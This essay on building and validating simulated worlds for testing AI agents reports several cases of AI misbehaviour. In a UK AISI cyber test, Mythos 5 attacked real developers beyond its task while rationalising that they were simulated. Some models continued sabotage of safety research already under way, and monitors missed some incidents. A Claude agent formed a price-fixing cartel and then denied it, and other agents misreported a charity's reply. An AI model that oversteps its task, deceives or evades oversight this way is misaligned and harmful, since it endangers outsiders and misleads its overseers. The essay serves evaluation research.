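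Once about four facts had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking, in 25 of 25 runs even with all 16 facts, which puts the true rate above 89 percent with 95 percent confidence. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the same incident and found that signs of real-world harm affected the agent more before the attack than during it. From one point before the attack, Mythos 5 started it in 83 percent of replays, but in only 13 percent when its notes warned that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the agent stopped on its own in 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when it received explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic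 calls this "momentum": the agent's own progress notes seemed to confirm that its plan was acceptable.

AISI's additions also came late, when the agent had already prepared the malicious code, which may explain why they had so little effect. But the wording differed too, since Anthropic's early warning was about harm and many of AISI's additions were about who the maintainer was. AISI saw a similar pattern in April 2026 in tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. No model started sabotage unprompted, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage already in progress 7 percent of the time.

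The same could happen in a city. An agent acting as mayor may never plan to flood a district if it learns on the first day that the district is inhabited, but may carry on if it learns this when the sluice gates are already half open. A stress test should supply such facts early in some runs and late in others.

### Was it only a game?

The excuse holds only if the agent mistakenly believed its targets were part of the simulation, had good reason to believe this, and attacked them because of it.

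The evidence is mixed on whether the agent believed the maintainers were real. At one point it wrote that the website it was using was "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Infobae reports that it treated the maintainers as simulated but described other users in the same conversation as real people.

The replays are the best evidence on whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nobody would get hurt. If it did, evidence that someone would get hurt should have made it attack less. The replays were also simulated, so an agent that ignored this evidence may have realized that they were. But when asked directly, Mythos 5 answered, given the same information, that a real person would be harmed, which counts against this explanation.

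Those answers depend somewhat on what the models are asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5 had poor grounds for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, although such assistants are just as common among real developers. In 12 percent it cited the date, 2026, even though that was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas a merely confused agent would be expected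 to err in both directions. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the agent finish its task, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence for the cause as indirect.

Anthropic had already reached a similar view in September 2026, after studying four other incidents in which its models attacked real systems during tests. It first said that the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated, but later regretted making such a strong claim based on what the models wrote. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw individual tool results without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

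In that investigation, unambiguous evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 stop, so its apparent belief may have had some influence. But an agent that stops only when it is certain is still dangerous, because even a one in ten chance that the people in a building are real is reason enough not to set fire to it.

The excuse therefore largely fails for Mythos 5, but it is still a reasonable explanation for much of what agents do in simulated towns. In *Emergence World*, a tool description invited agents to play a character bent on revenge, and an agent that accepts a role in a story has broken no promise. The agent in AISI's test, by contrast, exceeded the limits of a task that someone had actually given it. A town would provide better evidence if the operator set a few rules outside the story, such as a spending limit, and recorded whether the agent followed them.

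Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation. This is sound advice for discovering bad behaviour, but it isn't enough to predict what agents will do outside tests. In at least one comparable case outside testing, described by Anthropic, an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer to make him reverse his decision to reject its contribution to a software library.

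### Why newer models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the 100 simulated scenarios mentioned above two to five times per model to find out whether the July incident was a one-off. Each scenario gave the agent a cybersecurity task with a stated target and an opportunity to attack an outsider instead.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
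|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra has the best excuse for its attacks, because it nearly always wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replayed incident for this reason. Its attacks still went beyond its instructions. Mythos 5 attacked almost twice as often but rarely wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

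The Claude models released after Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked, but they also mentioned much more often that someone might be testing them. Anthropic suggests that better training contributed to the improvement, while AISI's researchers say they can't separate the effect of training from that of evaluation awareness. Both could have contributed, and the ranking alone can't show how much each did. Comparing newer models while suppressing their internal signals of evaluation awareness would help.

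A rate of zero is weak evidence of restraint if a practical obstacle stopped the agent, as in a town where agents have no tool for theft. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back from the attack, the main reason they gave in their reasoning was a practical obstacle. The other five models mostly wrote that the attack was harmful or out of scope.

In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its own account of the July test, Anthropic called the deception of the maintainer a severe form of dishonesty. It said it had seen nothing like it in its internal tests, but added that the model had pursued only the task it was given. It also considers the underlying failures "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Discussing the four other incidents earlier, it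 had judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. These positions are compatible, but only a test of ordinary work under pressure could show whether such behaviour is unlikely there.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had found that Mythos 5 behaved roughly as well as Opus 4.8. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders more than seven times as often, although Opus 4.8 frequently ran out of room before it could finish. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about realism and no permitted solution. After the incidents, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

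### Making a world harder to recognise as a test

The simplest improvement is to remove clues. Real records contain typing errors, irrelevant messages and half-finished jobs, while invented ones are often tidy and mention only what matters for the test. A designer can copy the format and clutter of a real city's reports, and check that file names and dates don't reveal the test. Removing clues can still be difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an agent in an isolated environment on its research platform and took precautions to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

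Testers usually judge a simulation by whether a model can distinguish it from the real thing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell evaluation from deployment. For a simulated city, a tester could show a judge 100 pairs of logs, each containing one simulated log and one real one. If the judge picks the real log 80 times, rather than the 50 expected by chance, it has found a reliable difference. The judge should be at least as capable as the agent, and it needs fresh logs for each new generation of models.

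But a world can fail this check and still be useful, because the tester mainly needs to know whether the clues change the agent's behaviour. To find out, the tester can continue the same saved city four times, with and without a fire, and in each case with and without an obvious clue, such as a folder named "simulation". If the clue makes no difference to how the agent fights the fire, suspicion is less of a worry for that agent and that kind of fire. However, the agent may have suspected a test even without the clue, so it makes sense to check the internal signals where they are available.

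Discarding every run in which the agent mentions a test can give a misleading failure rate. If an agent mentions a test in 40 of 100 runs, and fails in 2 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60, its failure rate is 14 percent across all runs and 20 percent without the suspicious ones. Neither figure can be taken as the rate in real use, because the agent may have become suspicious in the easier or stranger situations, so a tester should report both.

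Designers also cannot make a world realistic enough to convince every agent, because an agent may treat accurate details as evidence of simulation. Mythos 5 took a correct date as a sign of simulation, and in about 1 percent of its answers it cited agreement between independent sources as evidence that the world was fake. An agent that reasons this way could decide that a city is fake whether it is a perfect simulation or a real place.

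### Live internet access and recorded news

The easiest way to make a simulated world convincing is to connect it to the real one, but then mistakes there can affect real people. In AISI's test, the connection was deliberate. In Anthropic's four other incidents, the instructions said the environment had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. In one of them, 15 outside systems installed harmful software that Mythos 5 had published, and in another, Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records.

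Supervision can miss these incidents. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the harmful software because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's first search for such incidents, through about 141,000 transcripts, also missed one of the four. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests, and says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

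A simulated town needs much less from the internet than a cyber test does. *Emergence World* used live news and weather, but a designer can provide both without letting the agent send anything out:

| Source of news and weather | Can the agent affect outsiders? | Can the tester repeat a run exactly? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live internet | Yes | No, because the news changes | Harm to real people |
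| One-way feed, which delivers text but accepts none | Not directly | Only from a saved copy | No answer when the agent asks for more |
| Recorded news and weather | No, if the world is closed | Yes | The agent may notice gaps or remember the events |

For most disaster tests, the recorded version is the better choice because it allows paired runs in which both cities have the same storm and headlines. The designer has to keep the clock, weather and headlines consistent, and prefer material from after the model's training data ends so that the agent can't recall what happened next. Recorded news doesn't change in response to what the agent does. If a mayor asks a neighbouring city for help, the software has to make up a reply, which may not look real.

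A simulated world that is meant to be closed still needs checking, because Anthropic's tests were also meant to be closed. Before the first run, someone other than the designer should try to reach an outside address from every machine the agent can use. Blocking outgoing connections at a point the agent can't alter is safer than telling it not to use them.

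## Checking the simulated world against real events

A simulated town can be safely isolated and convincing to the agent, yet events in it may still unfold unrealistically. Its fires may spread too slowly, or its shopkeepers may keep every promise. The only way to find out is to compare the town with real events. Few people have done this for agents that run on language models, and the most detailed attempt so far is about desk lamps in Cairo.

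### Two lamps in Cairo

In October 2026, Ahmed and Khalil had GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers over chat. It had 7,000 Egyptian pounds and five shifts of three to four hours to build as many USB desk lamps from parts as it could. It could search the web, email shops and have a voice agent phone them, but only the workers could visit them. The workers weren't allowed to do any wiring, so Sol also had to find technicians.

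Sol had a working lamp by the third shift. A technician next door to an electronics shop had wired the light for 50 pounds, and a worker had mounted it on a folding phone stand that cost 180 pounds. The shop that sold the stand had five, but Sol only ever bought one. It sent the parts for six more lights to a technician 75 minutes away, turned down sheets of card that could have been made into stands, and finished with two lamps. The workers reported spending 3,045 pounds, about two thirds of it on rides and a courier.

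The city made the work harder. In 12 of 19 cases, a shop had none, too few or the wrong kind of an item when a worker first asked for it. About 60 calls and emails produced no usable quote. Even so, Ahmed and Khalil attribute the low total more to Sol's decisions than to the shops or workers.

They then rebuilt the first two shifts as a simulated task called Memphis. A second copy of Sol plays the workers, the shops and the traffic, using a file of facts about the 23 businesses that the workers or Sol had dealt with. The file includes the prices and stock counts that the workers had observed, and the software fills in missing ones with plausible values that it draws again for each seed.

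The language model made the simulated city too easy in some ways and too hard in others. In an early version, an agent taped light strips inside tubes of card, a design it had never tried, and every lamp worked. In another, the model made the workers unable to find the delivery address without the internet, so 14 finished lamps never arrived. Ahmed and Khalil added the missing facts and told the model to make shops fail, rides run late and technicians miss appointments at the rates they had measured in Cairo.

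Worker mistakes needed stricter control because, when the model chose them, all nine were late reports or detours of a few minutes. Ordinary software now randomly decides when a worker makes a mistake and what kind it is, and the model only simulates the consequences. A designer who uses a language model to run fire crews could do the same, since crews that never misread an order would make any mayor seem competent.

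The score is the number of working lamps delivered by the deadline. Ahmed and Khalil ran each model with and without a one-page hint about where to buy parts, who could do the wiring and how scarce stands were.

| Mean lamps per trial (95% interval) | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 (0.0–2.6) | 9.2 (7.4–11.2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2 (1.3–2.9) | 4.6 (2.0–7.2) |

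The high scores with the hint show that the task is possible in the simulated world, so the low scores without it must have another cause. The high scores don't show that Sol manages better than the other model when given good advice, because Ahmed and Khalil based the hint on Sol's mistakes and ran the two models with different supporting software.

Sol ran once on each of five seeds, and Opus ran three times on each. In Opus's first round, the average was 1.6 lamps with or without the hint. In its second, the average rose from 1.4 without the hint to 6.0 with it. Someone who ran only one round could have concluded either that the hint helped or that it made no difference.

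### How closely Memphis matches Cairo

Ahmed and Khalil compared the rates of eight kinds of setback in Cairo and in Sol's final ten trials. For six of them, the 90 percent intervals overlap. The other two happened too often in the simulation. All 44 long rides ran late, compared with 4 of 6 in Cairo, and 83 percent of first requests for an item failed, compared with 63 percent in Cairo.

Six out of eight is weaker evidence than it sounds. The model was told to produce these rates, so a match partly shows that it followed instructions. The real counts are also tiny. The technicians in Cairo wired two lights that reached a power test, and both worked. That gives an interval for the failure rate of 2 to 63 percent, which almost any simulation would overlap.

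A simulated failure rate can also match the real one for the wrong reason. Simulated technicians and shops missed 6 of 26 promised wiring times, which is compatible with the few cases in Cairo. But all six misses came from one shop that withdrew its offer to do the wiring, and the technicians who did the work kept all 20 of their promises. The facts file allowed only one technician in the city to be late, and no agent used that one. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that realistic delays of 30 to 60 minutes would have meant only 0.04 fewer lamps per trial with the hint, because the agents had ordered the wiring days ahead. If technicians ran about two hours late on the day of collection, the loss would be 1.2 to 2.3 lamps. A tester who compares rates should therefore also check who fails and when in the run.

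For each trial, a separate copy of Opus audited the full record for moments when the simulator or the grader, rather than the agent, had changed the number of lamps. These auditors judged seven of Sol's ten final trials fair, two mostly fair and one partly fair. Of Opus's 30 trials, they judged 24 fair, five mostly fair and one partly fair. "Fair" means faithful to the facts file, so the audits couldn't detect a mistake in the file itself, and none flagged the punctual technicians. A human review of four audits upheld three of the verdicts and 13 of 19 individual findings.

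Sol's final round was also bound to look good, because Ahmed and Khalil kept changing the simulator until a round passed their conditions, then stopped. Opus's three rounds on the unchanged simulator are a fairer check, and one of them would have failed.

The most interesting comparison is between the mistakes. These are the researchers' counts for the trials without the hint, two thirds of which, in Sol's case, used earlier versions of the simulator:

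| What Sol did in Cairo | Sol in Memphis (15 trials) | Opus in Memphis (15 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down ready-made stands or bought too few | 9 | 6 |
| Had the lights wired too late | 5 | 2 |
| Gave up looking for a scarce part that was still available | 7 | 11 |
| Left no margin for the delivery | 2 | 1 |

On one seed, Sol refused five folding stands and five clamp arms within the first fifteen minutes and ended up with lights strapped to water bottles, too low to light a page. On another, two finished lamps were two minutes from the client's door at the deadline. Two language models that labelled the trials blind found more mistakes than the researchers did. Both marked Sol as having given up a search too early in 14 of its 15 trials.

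Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge that part of this resemblance is built in. Stands are scarce in Memphis because they were scarce in Cairo, and the researchers developed the simulator knowing how Sol had failed, so an agent that makes the same choices will meet the same obstacles. The simulated workers also can't find a shop that isn't in the file, so persistence may help less than it would in the real city.

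But the facts file doesn't force an agent to refuse a stand that costs 180 pounds when it has 7,000 pounds to spend. In an earlier version with different code and simulated workers, 14 of Sol's 16 audited trials also failed because of improvised stands. This suggests that improvising stands is a habit of the agent, although both versions were based on the same week in Cairo. A more convincing test would be to simulate a task Sol had never attempted, record its mistakes, and only then give it real workers.

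Ahmed and Khalil say nothing they have found shows whether an agent that scores well in Memphis would also manage real people well. Their one real attempt, in Cairo, isn't directly comparable, because Sol had five shifts and its highest reasoning setting there but two shifts and a medium setting in Memphis. Of the three claims a simulation might support, Memphis supports discovery well, but whether it supports prediction remains open.

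### How simulator errors add up

Ahmed and Khalil also prove a limit on how far a simulated score can be from the real one. Take a moment at which the simulated and real worlds have the same history and the agent takes the same action in both. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any next event. It is 0 if they would respond identically and 1 if their possible responses have nothing in common. If a run has H steps and R is the highest possible score, then

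|average real score − average simulated score| ≤ R × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H),

where each ε is averaged over the situations that this agent reaches in the real world.

In the proof, the two worlds run side by side. As long as their histories match, the agent has seen the same things in both and can make the same choice. At each step, the random draws in the two worlds can be matched so that the results differ with a probability of only ε. The final scores are equal if every step matches, and otherwise differ by at most R. The chance that at least one step differs is no more than the sum of the chances for each step. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved an earlier version of this result in 2002.

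Suppose a mayor's run has 200 steps. On 190 ordinary steps the error is 0.001, and on 10 emergency steps it is 0.05 (both figures are invented). The sum is

190 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.19 + 0.50 = 0.69.

For a city scored from 0 to 1,000, the real average score could differ from the simulated one by up to 690 points. Emergencies take up 5 percent of the steps but account for 72 percent of this bound. Halving the error on ordinary steps would lower the bound to about 600 points, while halving it in emergencies would lower it to about 440.

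Emergencies thus add the most error where records are fewest. Years of records from this city would contain 19 ordinary steps for every emergency step. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so estimates for emergencies would be about 4.4 times as uncertain as those for ordinary steps, even if people recorded both equally carefully.

More observations don't fix every error. If the language model that simulates the city doesn't use the facts it was given, only an audit will help. If nobody has ever observed the situation, as with a city's first serious flood, there are no observations to average. In Sol's Memphis trials without the hint, about two thirds of the log entries that named a business named only businesses that Sol or the workers had dealt with. The share was lower for Opus, so more of its score probably depended on invented shops. A simulator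 built from one agent's experience may be less accurate for another agent that goes to different places.

The bound is a worst case, because many errors don't affect the score and some cancel out. The sum also overcounts a little. If the errors in the example don't depend on what happened earlier, the chance that the worlds ever diverge is 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.50. Nobody has measured ε for Memphis, so the bound doesn't guarantee anything about its scores.

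The formula would rarely guarantee a ranking of agents either. If each of two agents' simulated scores could be off by up to 0.69 of the maximum score, the scores would have to differ by more than 1.38 times the maximum to guarantee which agent is better in reality, and no gap can be that large. The bound is even weaker for long runs, because an error of 0.001 per step can add up to the whole range of scores after 1,000 steps. The formula is more useful for deciding what to record next, which for most towns is real emergencies.

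### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs published Vending-Bench in February 2025. In this test, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for months, ordering stock by email and setting prices. A formula determines how much customers buy, so they cannot haggle. Every model went off course in some runs, for example because it misread a delivery date. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

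That spring, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a messaging service. Some of its surroundings were still simulated. Its emails didn't reach anyone outside the experiment, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

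The shop lost money, and one of its failures had a clear precedent in the simulation. On 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and when staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. No one could have predicted these details from Vending-Bench, but it had already shown that an agent left to run a small business alone for long enough may lose track of what is true.

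Other failures came from the customers. Staff talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free items. One of them jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, which started a trend of requests for metal cubes, and the agent sold them for less than it had paid. When someone pointed out that an employee discount made little sense in a shop where nearly every customer was an employee, the agent announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. A simulation that models customers only with a sales formula leaves out this repeated bargaining.

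The agent also raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95. The simulated shopkeepers in Pokhara, which ran on different models, were just as passive. Their passivity may be unrealistic for people but fairly realistic for AI agents that run shops.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped a good deal, much more than adding a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent under the second agent, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled.

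Staff soon found other weaknesses. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until someone mentioned a 1958 US law that bans such deals. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered a staff member a security job at less than the minimum wage. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, it announced that a staff member had been elected chief executive. Anthropic concludes that simulations "only get you so far", partly because real deployment produces so many kinds of unexpected situations.

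The real shop wasn't representative either. Its customers worked for an AI company and were trying to trick the agent for fun. When they got bored, Anthropic gave the agent to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* to keep up the pressure. The failure rate therefore depended on who was shopping and how new the shop still felt to them. An operator would still have to weight these failures by how often ordinary customers try the same tricks.

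According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version of the simulation draws on real deployments, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delays. In another version, several agents run competing machines at one location. Futurism reports that a Claude model there organised a price-fixing cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

The main worry raised by the real shop is that an agent will give everything away, while in the simulated contest it is that an agent will cheat. Different models, instructions and opponents may explain the contrast. A tester would have to run the same model with the same instructions in both settings to find out how much is due to the simulation, and neither of Anthropic's accounts includes such a comparison.

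In the AI Village, a project that gives agents from several companies their own computers and a shared chat, the agents deal with outsiders by email. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how the agents built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated refusal. The agents treated the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and saved that to memory as something to mention in every later pitch. By the end, they were telling other prospects that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

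An ambiguous email and several rounds of summarising were enough to cause this error, without any deliberate deception. A designer can easily reproduce that. In a simulated city with a large fire, a neighbouring town could politely decline to lend its fire engines. A week later, the tester would check whether the mayor's notes list those engines as available.

### Simulated emergencies for driverless cars

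Driverless cars have a much longer record than shops or lamps. Their makers have simulated emergencies for years, and the cars have driven far enough for outsiders to compare the simulated results with real traffic.

One approach is to reconstruct real crashes. The robotaxi company Waymo (2021) simulated 72 fatal crashes from the Phoenix area, replacing one of the vehicles with its own. In two-vehicle crashes, it tried its car in place of each vehicle. The simulated car always avoided the crash or made it less severe, except when another vehicle hit it from behind.

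In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) added a baseline, a model of a sober human driver who never looks away from the danger. This baseline is demanding, since many real drivers are tired or looking at a phone. In 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes, Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, compared with 84 percent for the human model.

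Reconstructed crashes have the advantage that no designer had to invent them. However, they record how people crash, so they include speeding, drunk driving and running red lights but leave out failures that only a driverless car would have. A simulated town built from records of past disasters has the same gap, because people were in charge during those disasters too.

Another approach, adaptive stress testing, searches for failures that have never happened. Serious failures are so rare that drawing traffic situations at random wastes most of the effort, as *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains. The method instead uses a program that learns to choose what the surroundings do at each step, such as when a pedestrian steps out. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the goal as

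maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E,

where the s are the successive states of the simulation, the a are the choices the program makes for the surroundings, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. In words, the program looks for the most probable course of events that ends in a failure.

Engineers first used adaptive stress testing on a system that prevents aircraft collisions, and it would also suit a simulated city. Suppose a mayor can lose the city in two ways. One is an enormous fire, with a probability of 0.001. The other is a small fire (0.02) that coincides with a blocked road (0.1) and a late report (0.2), which has a probability of 0.0004 if the three are independent. The method looks for the most likely failure, so it returns the enormous fire. That may be the less useful answer if no mayor could have saved the city. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward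 Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to find the same kinds repeatedly. Building knowledge of driving into the search produced a wider range of failures. In a city, the tester could discard every disaster that also defeats the informed reference player.

P is also the probability in the simulator, not the real world. If the designer assumed that power cuts affect one street at a time, the search will never find one that affects a third of the city.

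The newest approach is to generate the scenes with a model. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced one that produces artificial camera images and laser-scanner readings for situations its cars have rarely met, including a tornado, a fire, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Engineers can also replay a recorded drive and change what the car did. In the announcement, Waymo shows scenes that look convincing but doesn't report how well the car's behaviour in a generated flood matches its behaviour in a real one.

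Three months later, Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It is unclear whether Waymo had tested such floods in simulation. A street with floating furniture may be easier to recognise as impassable than one under a foot of brown water. If so, designers who simulate the most spectacular version of a disaster could miss the version that makes an agent fail.

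### What happened on real roads

Waymo's driverless cars have a very good safety record in ordinary traffic. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries. The second figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

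The evidence on Waymo's cars is far better than any for a simulated town, but it tests the simulator only indirectly, because Waymo also tested the cars on real roads with people behind the wheel. Checking the simulator itself would require comparing its forecast crash rate for a new city with the rate later observed there.

Robotaxis have had more trouble with events that barely show up in the crash figures. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of the cars stopped in the middle of intersections with their hazard lights blinking.

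Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the gridlock. Waymo eventually paused the service.

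Suppose, using invented numbers, that the staff can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receive 20. In a small power cut they receive 50, and nobody notices a delay. In a large one they receive 90, so the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes ten minutes to reach the front. Simulating one car at one dark light, even thousands of times, would not reproduce this delay.

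The failures also made one another worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks too, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem that is hard to solve when the company treats each car as independent.

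On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

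Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May because of construction zones, recalled its cars in June and returned to the freeways in July. How Waymo tested its correction isn't public, so we can't tell whether simulation was at fault. Either way, the failure came back after four months of ordinary driving, which is a reason to keep every past incident as a permanent test and to vary details such as the signs, the lighting and the position of the workers.

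None of this contradicts the safety figures, because the human benchmark excludes freeways and a car that enters a closed road without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash. Similarly, an agent could have an excellent average record in a warehouse and still do something alarming on the one day the police close the street outside.

### How far the comparison carries to agents in towns

Driving is easier to simulate reliably than a town, so the good crash record of driverless cars is no reason to trust a simulated town. A near-collision is over in seconds, which leaves little time for simulator errors to add up, while an agent in a town may take thousands of actions in a month. Physics also limits what another car can do next, whereas a shopkeeper can refuse, lie, offer a discount or start a fad. And a robotaxi company can compare its simulator with hundreds of millions of miles of real driving,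 while Memphis can be compared with only one week in Cairo.

Their difficulties carry over better, because they had little to do with driving. A company that runs copies of one agent in 50 warehouses may have a single person on call for all of them. When a storm hits the region, every agent may ask for approval at once, possibly over a phone network that has just failed. In a simulated world with one warehouse and a manager who replies instantly, each agent would get a perfect score. The remedy is to simulate whatever the agents share, with a realistic limit on its capacity.

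Testers can also record forecasts before real events. Before the storm season, an operator with many sites could write down how often the simulated agent orders generators too late, then count how often the real agent does. This comparison needs many storms. If the forecast is 30 percent and the real agent is late in 3 of 10 storms, the 95 percent interval for its true rate is 7 to 65 percent. If it is late in 30 of 100, the interval narrows to 21 to 40 percent. Small incidents are more common than large ones, so they provide more chances to check the simulation, but a simulation that is accurate for an hour's power cut may not be accurate for a day's.

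Events in San Francisco cast doubt on that assumption. Waymo says its confirmation request system had worked during smaller power cuts. In the invented queue above, 50 or even 59 requests a minute cause no delay, but at 61 the backlog grows until the emergency ends. A tester who can check a simulated town only against small real events should at least keep enlarging the simulated event until some resource runs out, then find out how much of that resource the real town has.
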